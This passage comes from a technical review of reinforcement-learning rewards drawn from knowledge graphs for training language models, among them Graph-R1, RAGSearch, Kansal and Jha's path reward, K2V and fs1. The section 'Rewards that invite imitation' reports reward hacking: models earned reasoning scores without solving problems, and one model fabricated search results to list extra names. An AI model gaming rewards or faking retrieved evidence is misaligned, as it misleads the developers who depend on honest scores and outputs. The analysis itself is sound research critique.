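The rest of the training resembles that of an ordinary reward model. It uses pairs of paths, one sound and one with an error, and pushes the sound path's score above the other's by a set margin. It does this both for the complete paths and at the first wrong step, so that the system can drop a bad path early.

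Chen and colleagues use these scores to guide a search of the graph while the system is answering, not to train a model that answers questions. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly extends the paths that have scored well so far and occasionally tries neglected ones. The system returns the last entities on the highest-scoring paths as its answers.

They tested the system on a graph linking diseases, genes and microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes), on a graph of Chinese criminal law, and on CWQ. It beat strong competitors by an average of 1.18%, a small gain for the added complexity. Because *p* is only an estimate, the strict scoring can also penalise sound paths. If the model wrongly judges one step unreliable, no later step can restore the path's score.

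### AutoGraph-R1: a reward for the graph builder

All of these methods take the graph as given. *AutoGraph-R1*, by Tsang, Bai and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to the language model that builds the graph. Such a model normally extracts triples without any information about whether they will later help to answer a question. Here, its reward depends on how useful the finished graph is for question answering.

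Suppose a model extracts a graph from the Curie documents twice, and the two graphs are identical except that only the first includes (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris). Only the first graph could then answer a question about his country of birth, so training would favour whatever the model did to produce it.

The approach could reduce the omissions that limit answers to counting and multi-hop questions. It also ties the graph to the training questions, because the builder is not rewarded for keeping facts that none of those questions needs or penalized for false triples that none of them touches.

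### RAGSearch: can repeated searching replace the graph?

Agents that search ordinary text repeatedly, as Search-R1 does, might make graphs unnecessary. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RAGSearch to test this.

They compared plain retrieval with five alternatives: Microsoft's GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2, HyperGraphRAG (which uses the same kind of hypergraph as Graph-R1), LinearRAG (which links entities without naming the relations) and RAPTOR, whose tree of summaries is not a knowledge graph. Qwen2.5 7B used them in four ways:

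- With one retrieval, it searches once and answers.
- Search-o1, an untrained agent, searches whenever it decides that it lacks something, and condenses what it finds.
- GraphSearch, also untrained, splits the question into smaller ones and checks whether the evidence is sufficient.
- The trained agents, Search-R1 for text and Graph-R1 for graphs, learned by GRPO on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with up to five searches each.

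The table covers the three multi-hop sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A response counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere. The graph figures are for the best of the five alternatives on each set, and the averages are calculated from Fan and colleagues' results.

| Set-up | Plain retrieval, average | Best alternative, average | Lead on HotpotQA | Lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA | Lead on MuSiQue | Average lead |
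|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 9.0 | 35.9 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 20.4 | 32.5 | 41.9 | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 27.9% | 53.5% | 17.7 | 32.7 | 26.4 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents narrow the gap between plain and graph retrieval, particularly when trained, but their figures support this only weakly. With the two untrained agents, the average gap fell from 27.23 points to 26.59, although one of them widened it. The other, Search-o1, narrowed the gap because the graph systems did worse with it than with a single retrieval, while plain retrieval hardly changed. The trained agents reduced the gap by 1.6 points. Graph retrieval's lead shrank with every agent on HotpotQA but grew with every agent on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

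On the three sets of mostly single-fact questions, the graph systems had only a small advantage in every set-up. They led by an average of 0.5 points with one retrieval, 1.1 with Search-o1, 5.1 with GraphSearch and 1.1 with the trained agents.

### Different texts behind the two scores

A lead of 27 points is far larger than the leads in earlier comparisons. When both systems used the same documents, Han and colleagues measured a lead of three points for HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA, and its developers measured a lead of 9.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

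One reason may be that plain retrieval and the graph systems in RAGSearch did not search the same text. Plain retrieval searched a 2018 copy of all of Wikipedia. The graphs came from what Fan and colleagues call the context of each question, meaning the passages that accompany it in the test sets. For multi-hop questions, these include the passages that contain the answer. The graph systems therefore had a much smaller collection to search, while plain retrieval had to find the same evidence among millions of other passages. The benchmark can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the easier search.

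One of Fan and colleagues' measurements complicates this explanation. On HotpotQA, Search-o1 found the needed documents about equally often with plain retrieval (79.4%) and with HippoRAG 2 (80.3%), but its answers were correct far more often with HippoRAG 2. If those figures are comparable, the difference in accuracy arose after the documents had been found, perhaps because plain retrieval returned more distracting passages alongside them. The benchmark does not test plain retrieval on the graphs' own source passages, which would settle the matter.

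The scoring rule also affects the size of the gap. The looser rule favours long responses, which have more chances to contain the right answer. By F1, the graph systems' average lead on HotpotQA and MuSiQue was 12.8 points with one retrieval, 11.0 with Search-o1 and 12.6 with the trained agents. In two of these three cases, the lead was roughly half of what it was by the looser rule. GraphSearch had the best scores by the looser rule, but its answers were so long that its F1 was below 15 on every set.

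The graph systems did give steadier results. Search-o1's score on HotpotQA varied less between runs with HippoRAG 2 than with plain retrieval. The cost of building the graphs ranged from nothing for LinearRAG, which calls no language model, to $13.19 per million tokens of text for Microsoft's GraphRAG.

### Larger models

Fan and colleagues also repeated some of the tests with models of other sizes, on HotpotQA, MuSiQue, Natural Questions and PopQA. For the trained agents, the average advantage from using a graph fell from 14.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 9.8 with 7 billion. For Search-o1, it fell from 7.8 points with 7 billion parameters to 7.2 with 32 billion. Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger models can partly make up for the lack of a graph by reasoning.

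These averages mix two kinds of question, and separating them gives a different picture:

| Agents | Model size | Average lead, HotpotQA and MuSiQue | Average lead, Natural Questions and PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3 billion | 22.9 | 6.5 |
| Trained | 7 billion | 20.1 | −0.6 |
| Search-o1 | 7 billion | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Search-o1 | 32 billion | 14.8 | −0.4 |

The graphs' lead narrowed mostly on the simpler questions, where plain retrieval slightly overtook them. On multi-hop questions, the lead fell by about three points for the trained agents but did not fall for Search-o1, whose gap on MuSiQue grew from 19.8 to 23.4. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and graph and plain retrieval still searched different texts, so the trend is a poor guide to how much a graph would help a current model.

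## Rewards from a graph the model does not see when it answers (2026)

Graph-R1, KG-R1 and Explore-on-Graph need a graph both during and after training. Kansal and Jha used a graph based on UMLS only during training, and their medical model then answers from its parameters alone. Dedhia and colleagues' procedure produces each training question along with a path through the graph, which a program can compare with the model's reasoning.

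### Fine-tuning first

Supervised fine-tuning on 19,660 questions with worked reasoning first teaches the model medical facts and an answer format. GRPO on another 5,000 questions then rewards answers the model writes itself. All the training questions have one to three hops, while those in the test, ICD-Bench, have two to five.

Kansal and Jha settled on this split after trying reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Before this training, the model scored 65.0% on ICD-Bench. Rewarding correct answers raised its score to 69.4% after 12 hours of training on 5,000 questions, and to 70.2% after 65 hours on all 24,660. Fine-tuning alone reached 70.9%.

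Adding the path reward to these runs made the results 1.8 to 3.3 points worse at all three training sizes tested. One possible reason is that a model that has not yet learned the facts can name few of the right entities.

### The reward

The total reward is the sum of two parts:

- The answer reward is +0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
- The path reward is 1.2 × coverage, plus 0.3 if the reasoning matches at least two items on the path, up to a maximum of 1.5.

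Coverage is the share of the path's entities that appear in the model's reasoning. Another factor lowers the path reward for repetitive text. The maximum of 1.5 has no effect, because 1.2 and 0.3 add up to 1.5.

The path for the Curie question has four entities: Marie Curie, Pierre Curie, Paris and France. The table counts each as one token and leaves out the repetition penalty. The third response might correctly explain that Pierre Curie was born in Paris, the capital of France, but then answer with the country where Marie Curie was born.

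| Response | Answer reward | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France", naming all four entities | +0.1 | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 1.6 |
| "France", naming only France | +0.1 | 1.2 × 1/4 = 0.3 | 0.4 |
| "Poland", naming all four entities | −1 | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "Poland", naming only Marie Curie | −1 | 1.2 × 1/4 = 0.3 | −0.7 |

The wrong answer in the third row gets a higher reward than the correct answer in the second. The difference is only 0.1, but GRPO magnifies it. Kansal and Jha sampled two answers per question. With two rewards, the average lies halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the distance, so the higher one always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1. Only their ranking matters, so rewards of 0.5 and 0.4 (average 0.45, standard deviation 0.05) produce the same advantages as rewards of 1.6 and −0.7 (average 0.45, standard deviation 1.15).

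If the model wrote the second and third responses as a pair, training would make "Poland" more likely and "France" less likely. Such reversals are probably uncommon. In this example, a correct answer that names at least two of the entities earns at least 1.0, which is more than any wrong answer can earn.

The path reward more often affects pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, since the answer reward alone cannot separate them. In these pairs, the response that names more of the path gets the higher reward. If a model has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, 62.5% of pairs are of this kind.

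### Words without relations

Kansal and Jha's pseudocode extracts triples from the reasoning and checks them against the path. However, the formula in their paper only compares sets of words, and they write on their project page that "we just compare tokens". The formula does not include the relations or the order of the entities. "France is a city in Paris, where Marie Curie gave birth to Pierre Curie" is false throughout, yet it would earn the full path reward of 1.5. With "France" as the final answer, the total would be 1.6, the highest possible.

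The 0.3 bonus is meant to require two distinct entities. But if the program splits names into single words, "Marie Curie" alone counts as two matches.

The question format also makes some matches easy. A model that repeats "Marie Curie" from the question and then discusses every option, including France, has named two of the four entities before working anything out, which is worth 0.9. In the sample responses that Kansal and Jha published, the model goes through the options one at a time.

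The formula can also undervalue good reasoning that uses different terms from the graph. For example, "the French capital" does not match "Paris", and a doctor's synonym for a disease may not match the graph's label.

The test is still informative on average. The model does not see the path, so it has to supply the intermediate entities from what it has learned. If it names Pierre Curie and Paris, that is some evidence that it found the right connection, but not proof that it understood it.

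### The 14-billion-parameter model

Kansal and Jha applied the method unchanged to the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning. That version scored 75.95% on ICD-Bench, and the version trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning scored 83.62%.

They report gains of 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions. The gain on the shorter questions follows from the totals:

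| Questions | Number | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two and three hops | 3,000 | About 7.4 points |
| Four hops | 450 | 7.5 points |
| Five hops | 225 | 11.1 points |
| All | 3,675 | 7.7 points |

Kansal and Jha regard the widening gap as a sign that the model has learned to combine facts. The evidence for widening comes entirely from the five-hop questions, where 11.1 points amount to 25 more correct answers. The gain on those questions is probably real, but there are so few of them that chance could explain the increase from 7.5 to 11.1 points. The results still show improvement on paths longer than any in training.

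Longer paths evidently did not make the questions harder. The model's best score, 89.3%, was on the five-hop questions. The fine-tuned version scored about 78% on these, slightly better than on the test as a whole.

One published example, about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma (a bone cancer) who needs treatment to rebuild muscle, suggests why. The five-hop path passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide before it reaches pregnancy and oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The model's reasoning did not mention brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide and included the false statement that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", but the model still correctly chose the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids. A model can therefore answer the question without following most of the path.

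Difficulty ratings separate the questions better than hop counts do. On the hardest of five groups, the original model scored 19.9%, the fine-tuned version 48.9% and the version with both stages 56.8%. With 16 votes per question, the two-stage version scored 9.4 points more than the larger QwQ-Med-3 on the hardest group and 2.5 points less on the easiest. The comparison puts QwQ-Med-3 at a disadvantage because the difficulty ratings reflect the errors of the model it was trained from.

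Kansal and Jha also report that their model scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Unlike those two, their model had trained on questions from this graph.

They also tested whether the model relied on the order of the options. Rearranging the wrong options lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. Because the correct option kept its place, this test could not reveal a preference for particular letters.

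### What the path reward adds

Kansal and Jha report no 14-billion-parameter model trained with the answer reward alone, so the results at that size do not isolate the effect of the path reward. They did compare rewards on the 8-billion-parameter model. Every GRPO run below started from a model fine-tuned on 19,660 questions.

| Training | ICD-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.9% |
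| GRPO, path reward only | 79.3% |
| GRPO, plain answer reward (1 or 0) | 79.5% |
| GRPO, penalised answer reward (+0.1 or −1) | 79.5% |
| GRPO, plain answer reward and path reward | 68.0% |
| GRPO, penalised answer reward and path reward | 82.2% |
| GRPO, all rewards together | 55.2% |

Reinforcement learning with the penalised answer reward, which uses an ordinary answer key, accounts for 8.7 points of the improvement over fine-tuning. The path reward adds another 2.7 points, a little under a quarter of the total.

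The path reward alone did almost as well as the answer reward, although it does not depend on which option the model chose. Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that a graph can guide training without an answer key. But the last entity on a path is often the answer, so naming the path and choosing the right option are closely related.

Two pairs of runs in the table are hard to reconcile. The plain answer reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalised version gives +0.1 and −1. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which removes this difference, so the two rewards are equivalent and their scores are almost the same (79.46% and 79.54%).

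With the path reward added, the two versions should still behave almost identically. A correct answer gets 1.0 points more than a wrong one under the plain reward and 1.1 more under the penalised reward, before the path reward is counted. With two samples, the 0.1 difference matters only if the wrong answer's path reward exceeds the correct answer's by between 1.0 and 1.1. No pair in the Curie example falls in that range. Yet one version scored 68.0% and the other 82.2%.

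Kansal and Jha attribute the difference to the penalty for wrong answers, which they say encourages the model to explore. If the runs otherwise had the same settings, the formula offers little support for that explanation. The weaker run may instead have gone wrong in training, since they describe the combination as unstable. They report only one score for each reward, so it is unclear how much the 2.7-point gain would change if the runs were repeated.

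Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, while GRPO adjusted all the parameters. When Kansal and Jha restricted GRPO to the added parameters, accuracy fell to 66.8%, below fine-tuning alone. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore depend on how much of the model it could change.

### Rewards that invite imitation

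The model's result fell to 55.2%, 10 points lower than before any training, which shows how easily a score for reasoning can do harm. That run also included two other rewards that do not use the graph.

One reward compared the words in the model's reasoning with those in an example written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other scored signs of orderly thinking. Half of the score depended on writing more than 20 characters, 30% on words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% on numbered lists. A model can meet all three conditions without solving the problem, and Kansal and Jha found that this reward often led to reward hacking.

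The path reward is harder to earn because it requires particular medical terms, but a response could still earn it by listing plausible terms. The repetition penalty discourages only repetitive text, so it does not penalise a long response that mentions many different diseases.

Giving the model access to a graph does not remove the problem, which also occurred when KG-R1's developers trained it with PPO. In an example from *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, the model had to name the director of *Inception*. It wrote its own version of the search result, listing Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan beside Christopher Nolan, and then gave all five names as its answer.

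One remedy is to count only facts that a search program has returned. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) does this for an agent that searches a graph, rewarding it for the share of a question's supporting triples that it retrieves. A triple that the model recalls from memory earns nothing. This design is unsuitable for offline use, where the model has to learn to recall the facts.

### K2V: no credit for reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

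Answer gating prevents the reversal in the Curie example because a wrong answer then earns no reward for its reasoning. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate in *Knowledge-to-Verification*. Their method, K2V, covers agriculture, law and medicine, and starts from ordinary text instead of a curated graph.

Qwen2.5 72B extracts a graph from the text. A program then takes two connected triples and hides one of their three entities. For example, it might hide Paris in (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) and (Paris, capital of, France). The language model turns the rest into a sentence with a gap, such as "Pierre Curie was born in ____, the capital of France." The hidden name is the answer, so a simple program can check the response.

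The same language model writes a checklist for scoring the reasoning on each question. It starts with general criteria that Yuan and colleagues based on marking guides for American Advanced Placement courses, and adapts them to the question and its answer. For the Curie example, one item might be whether the reasoning identifies the city as a national capital. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, reads the reasoning and answers yes or no to each item.

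The total reward has three parts:

- up to 0.75 for the right format;
- 6 for the correct answer;
- the share of checklist items passed, from 0 to 1, but only if the answer is correct.

A correct, perfectly formatted answer that passes eight of ten items therefore receives a reward of 7.55. A wrong answer receives at most 0.75, however good its reasoning looks.

Yuan and colleagues removed one part at a time from the training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows accuracy on one test per field. The version of MedQA here uses questions from Chinese medical licensing exams.

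| Version | SeedBench (agriculture) | LawBench (law) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 62.8% | 43.3% | 78.5% |
| No reward for reasoning | 61.6% | 38.0% | 75.9% |
| Reward for reasoning, but no gate | 53.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% |
| No reward for the answer | 43.5% | 36.9% | 66.9% |

With the gate, rewarding the reasoning raised scores on all three tests by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Without it, the model did worse than one that received no reward for reasoning. Its checklist scores were high, but its answers were often wrong. It had also learned to write much longer responses, which tend to satisfy more checklist items.

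The version without a reward for the answer produced even longer responses, until the computers ran out of memory and training stopped after about 500 steps.

A likely cause of the harm from removing the gate is groups in which every answer is wrong. Wrong answers can't outscore right ones, because a correct answer earns 6 points and the checklist is worth only 1. Yuan and colleagues trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also normalises rewards within each group, and sampled eight answers per question. Suppose all eight are wrong, and one passes six of ten checklist items while the others pass five. The first gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get if only correctness were rewarded. One extra checklist item can therefore reinforce a wrong answer this strongly if such groups remain in training.

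The size of the answer reward mattered much less than the gate. The MedQA score stayed between 76.3% and 78.8% when the reward changed from 6 to other values between 2 and 10.

Unlike Kansal and Jha's model, K2V was also tested on questions from outside its own graphs. Averaged over three tests per field, the 3-billion-parameter version beat Qwen's general-purpose model of the same size by 8.1 points in agriculture, 4.3 in medicine and 2.8 in law. In all three fields, it also beat a version trained on multiple-choice questions made by Dedhia and colleagues' method. The smaller gain in law is consistent with the difficulty of checking legal reasoning automatically.

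Preparing the data took about 282 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, including 201 hours to build the graphs. Using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for all of this work instead of the larger one lowered the MedQA score only from 78.5% to 76.7%.

### A gated path reward for neuroscience

K2V's gate controls a checklist, whereas Stephen and Jha (2026) applied a gate to a path reward in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*. Their graph comes from a single textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*. One language model extracted triples, and two others had to approve each one. This left 6,157 triples, which another program expanded to 19,755, again with approval from both models.

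They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 39,000 questions with one or two hops, then applied GRPO to another 5,000 with two hops, sampling four answers to each. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with a deduction of up to 1 for excessive length. The path reward applies only to correct answers:

path reward = 0.8 × coverage + 0.3 for at least two matches, up to a maximum of 0.8.

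As in Kansal and Jha's formula, repetition lowers the score. The maximum matters this time, because the two parts could otherwise add up to 1.1. The maximum keeps the path reward below the value of a correct answer, but it also weakens the check on reasoning. A two-hop path has three entities, and naming any two of them gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 0.83, which exceeds the maximum. For a question leading from Pierre Curie through Paris to France, a model can earn the full path reward without mentioning Paris.

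The test has 1,000 questions of each length, all made from the same graph.

| Model | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| With fine-tuning and GRPO | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% |

Fine-tuning added 9.2 points on average and GRPO 2.2. The gain from GRPO was largest on the longest questions, which Stephen and Jha credit to the path reward. They trained no version with the answer reward alone and none without the gate, so the results cannot show what either contributed. (Their pseudocode also leaves out the gate that the text describes.)

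Stephen and Jha credit the model with more reasoning than their example supports. The question describes mice that lose fine motor control when researchers silence certain neurons. They say the model identifies these as local interneurons and links them to the cerebellum, as the path does. The printed reasoning mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum. In it, the model describes the symptoms, eliminates three options and picks the fourth, which is correct.

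The paper also describes three recurring kinds of error but does not count them. The model may take the wrong next step from an entity with many links, or confuse similar entities, such as two types of receptor. It may also name the right entities but get the relation wrong, for instance by describing one brain region as inhibiting another that it only modulates. A reward based on matching words gives the model no direct incentive to correct this last kind of error.

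### The original formula with a gate

Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, kept all the numbers in Kansal and Jha's reward and added a gate that gives every wrong answer −1. In the Curie example, the wrong answer that names all four entities now gets −1 instead of 0.5, so the correct answer that names only France scores higher, at 0.4. Two wrong answers always tie, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

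The researchers used two extracted graphs, one for diabetes and one for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They first fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on one-hop questions covering every triple. Some of the fine-tuned versions then went through a step the researchers call repair. For each fact that the fine-tuned model got wrong, another language model judged whether the triple, the question or the fine-tuned model was at fault. The researchers then fine-tuned the model further on the facts it lacked, and removed faulty triples and facts it repeatedly failed to learn from the test.

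GRPO training on about 5,500 one-hop and two-hop questions improved accuracy on longer questions by 0.1 to 1.2 points without repair and by 1.3 to 3.3 points with it. In an earlier trial, training on only two-hop questions made the models forget single facts.

Repair and the gate may both have made training safer, but Fonseka and Jha tested only repair. They cite Stephen and Jha as showing that a gate makes training more stable, but that paper reports no run without a gate. K2V's experiment, which concerns a checklist, remains the clearest evidence for gating.

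The gate probably had little effect in this setting, because the fine-tuned models already answered 96% to 98% of the one-hop validation questions correctly before GRPO. Usually both sampled answers would be right and the path reward would determine which scored higher, so most of the training signal would come from matching words.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

Gating gives no credit for partial success. Stephen and Jha cite this as a reason to fine-tune the model first, so that it answers correctly often enough to earn path rewards.

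Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, reversed the gate by letting reasoning affect the reward only when the answer is wrong. They trained agents that search text, using questions based on paths in Wikidata. Every correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns up to 0.3, depending on its coverage, which is how many of the path's entities, excluding the correct answer, appear in the agent's reasoning. The program divides each response's coverage by the best coverage in the group.

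The table applies all four formulas to the same Curie responses, treated as one group and ignoring penalties for length and repetition.

| Response | Kansal and Jha | Fonseka and Jha | Stephen and Jha | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France", naming all four | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| "France", naming only France | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| "Poland", naming all four | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.3 |
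| "Poland", naming only Marie Curie | −0.7 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |

Only Kansal and Jha's formula ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. The last design also avoids penalising a correct answer that takes another route. When every answer in a group is wrong, it lets the model learn by reinforcing the best of them, which may also have caused the trouble in K2V without its gate.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 54.9 on seven question-answering tests with the original training method, 55.2 with questions based on graph paths, and 56.1 with partial credit as well. Scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 between repeated runs, so the 0.9-point improvement from partial credit is small but fairly reliable.

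Wu and colleagues also measured the correlation between coverage and a correct answer to see how informative the matches were. It started near or below zero and rose to 0.16 during training, which is still weak. They caution that coverage may partly reflect how long a response is or how much the agent searched.

### What comes from the graph

All of these papers describe rewards based on a graph, but language models determine much of what the rewards measure.

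| Method | Supplied by the graph | Supplied by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha | The entities that the reasoning should name | The question, its options and the answer key |
| Yuan and colleagues | The hidden name that serves as the answer | The graph itself, the wording of the question, the checklist and the verdict on each item |
| Stephen and Jha | The entities that the reasoning should name | The triples and their approval, the question, its options and the answer key |
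| Fonseka and Jha | The entities that the reasoning should name | The question, its options, the answer key and the decisions about faulty triples |
| Wu and colleagues | The answer and the entities on the way to it | The choice of which links to follow and the wording of the question |

Only K2V uses a language model to judge the reasoning during training. In the other four methods, a program compares words, which takes little compute and gives the same score every time. K2V's judge can recognise a synonym or a false relation, but it can also make mistakes and, as the experiments without a gate showed, can give text a higher score for being longer. The model that writes the checklist receives the question and the answer but not the triples, so K2V does not check the reasoning against the graph.

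In the multiple-choice designs, the correct answer can differ from the end of the path, as in the test question whose path ended with nitric oxide but whose correct option was sildenafil. If a similar question appeared in training, Kansal and Jha's answer reward would be higher for choosing sildenafil, while their path reward would be higher for mentioning nitric oxide.

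## Using one graph for training, answering and testing (2025–2026)

Kansal and Jha's medical graph supplied the training questions, the path reward and the test. KG-R1 and Explore-on-Graph also consult a graph after training. Using one graph for more of these purposes leaves fewer independent checks on the result.

### Three arrangements

| | Graph only while answering | Graph only in training | Graph in both |
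|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Think-on-Graph, HippoRAG | Kansal and Jha's model, K2V | KG-R1, Explore-on-Graph |
| How does a correction reach users? | The next search returns the corrected fact | Developers redo the affected questions and rewards, then train again | The next search returns the corrected fact, but what the model memorised stays until developers retrain it |
| Can a user trace an answer to a fact? | Often, to a retrieved triple or passage, although the model may have answered from memory | No; a reader can only compare the written reasoning with the graph afterwards | Sometimes, but training may have put the same fact in the model's parameters |
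| What does a question cost? | A search, plus the tokens needed to read its results | Only the model's own reasoning and answer | Usually several searches, plus the tokens needed to read their results |
| Can the model read the material that grades it? | The graph grades nothing | No, unless the path leaks into the prompt | Yes, if the rewards come from the graph it searches |

The third arrangement seems to combine the advantages of the other two, but it makes the effect of correcting the graph less predictable. KG-R1, for example, answered some questions correctly without retrieving the answer. If the correct answer to one of those questions changed, updating the graph might not change the model's answer.

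It also weakens the path reward, because Explore-on-Graph's model can copy triples from its prompt, whereas Kansal and Jha's model has to recall the entities. A match by their model is therefore better evidence of what it has learned.

### Storing facts or looking them up

No published study appears to have directly compared a model that searches a graph with a second copy of the model trained with rewards from the same graph, giving both the same questions. The closest is *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards.

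They took 150 films from MetaQA, a film graph with accompanying questions. For each film they trained a separate set of LoRA parameters, called an adapter, on a text listing the film's facts. The base model, Qwen3.5 2B, then answered new questions about the film without seeing the text. On facts that usually have one answer, such as the director or release year, the adapters raised exact-match accuracy from 0.7% to 25.0%.

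Pulici and colleagues report no score for prompts that contain the same facts, but they write that the base model can then read the answer directly and that the adapters make no difference. For this small model, looking a fact up was evidently much more reliable than storing it.

The facts about a typical film took up 60 tokens in a prompt, or 188 bytes. Its adapter took up 10.4 MiB, about 58,000 times as much, and correcting one fact means retraining it. Adapters for a million entities would fill about 10 TiB. Using an adapter avoids adding those 60 tokens to the prompt for each question, and would avoid more in a graph with more facts about each entity. But loading an adapter also takes time, which the experiment did not measure.

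Storing knowledge in adapters didn't remove the need for search either, because the system still had to choose the right adapter. When the researchers withheld a film's own adapter, using the one for the most similar film didn't help.

Experiments with documents show a smaller gap. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), a language model wrote new text about the entities in a collection of documents and the relations between them, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text. Its accuracy without the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, an increase of over 80% of what retrieval gave. The trained model also did better than the original when both could retrieve passages.

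Two studies of adapters trained on documents also favour combining the adapters with text in the prompt. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports the best overall results when the documents are in both. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) finds that adapters help with multi-hop questions and noisy passages but lose details that text in the prompt preserves. None of these experiments used a path reward, so they are only indirect evidence about models like Kansal and Jha's.

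### When the answer path enters the prompt

Offline training with a path reward works only if the training prompt leaves out the path. Suppose the prompt for the Curie question listed the path from Marie Curie to France. A model could copy the four names, answer "France" and earn 1.6, the highest reward under Kansal and Jha's formula. But it would have learned to copy from a list that won't be there when a user asks a question.

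The prompt that Kansal and Jha published for reinforcement learning avoids this. It contains formatting instructions and asks for one of four letters, and only the scoring program receives the path. However, the path influenced the earlier supervised fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was given it when writing the worked reasoning.

This problem is milder because the model being trained still sees only the question. But, like Explore-on-Graph's model, it may learn from such examples to work backwards from an answer.

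### fs1: training on paths, testing elsewhere

In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2026) used the same approach in a method called fs1 and tested it on several outside question sets. They started with 3,519 questions from CWQ and matched the entities to Wikidata. A program found the shortest paths between the entities in each question and its listed answers. They then gave each question and its paths to two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out their reasoning.

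When the models saw the paths, 67% of their final answers matched the key, compared with 51% when they saw none. The other 33% did not match, even though each path ended at a listed answer. Known errors in CWQ's answer key may explain some of these mismatches.

The researchers kept the 3,886 examples with correct answers and used them to fine-tune eight models with 360 million to 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 3,434 correct examples written without paths. All the models then answered about 23,900 questions from six test sets without using a graph.

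The main reported result is a gain of 6 to 14 points for the largest model over its original version. The scoring counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, so it gives an upper limit, since a user would need some way to recognise the correct attempt.

Most of the benefit disappears with one attempt per question. The table shows the published accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models, averaged over the six test sets with equal weight for each set.

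| Model size | Original | Asked to think step by step | Fine-tuned without paths | Fine-tuned with paths (fs1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.8% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 22.0% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| 3 billion | 28.2% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 28.1% |
| 7 billion | 35.9% | 36.3% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| 14 billion | 39.0% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| 32 billion | 41.8% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.0% |

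The paths clearly helped only the smallest of these models. Fine-tuning on the examples written without paths gave a higher average for six of the eight models, including two from another family. For the model with 32 billion parameters, asking the original version to think step by step did slightly better than either kind of fine-tuning.

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas attribute the improvement to the paths because it made no difference which of the two reasoning models wrote the examples. However, both models had been given paths, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the paths from that of learning from worked reasoning.

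They also found that fs1 helped most with questions of three or more hops, again counting the best of 16 attempts. They assumed that any question without a recorded Wikidata relation needed more than three hops, so the hop counts are uncertain.

The researchers checked for leaked questions and found few close matches between the sets, but CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA all draw on Freebase, so they are not fully independent. K2V is stronger evidence that training from a graph can carry over, because it improved results on outside tests in agriculture, law and medicine.

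### ICD-Bench and the graph behind it

Kansal and Jha's comparison with leading models has no such outside test. They present using one graph for questions, rewards and testing as a way to keep training and evaluation consistent. However, a model can then also improve its score by learning patterns specific to that graph and to the language model that turned its paths into questions.

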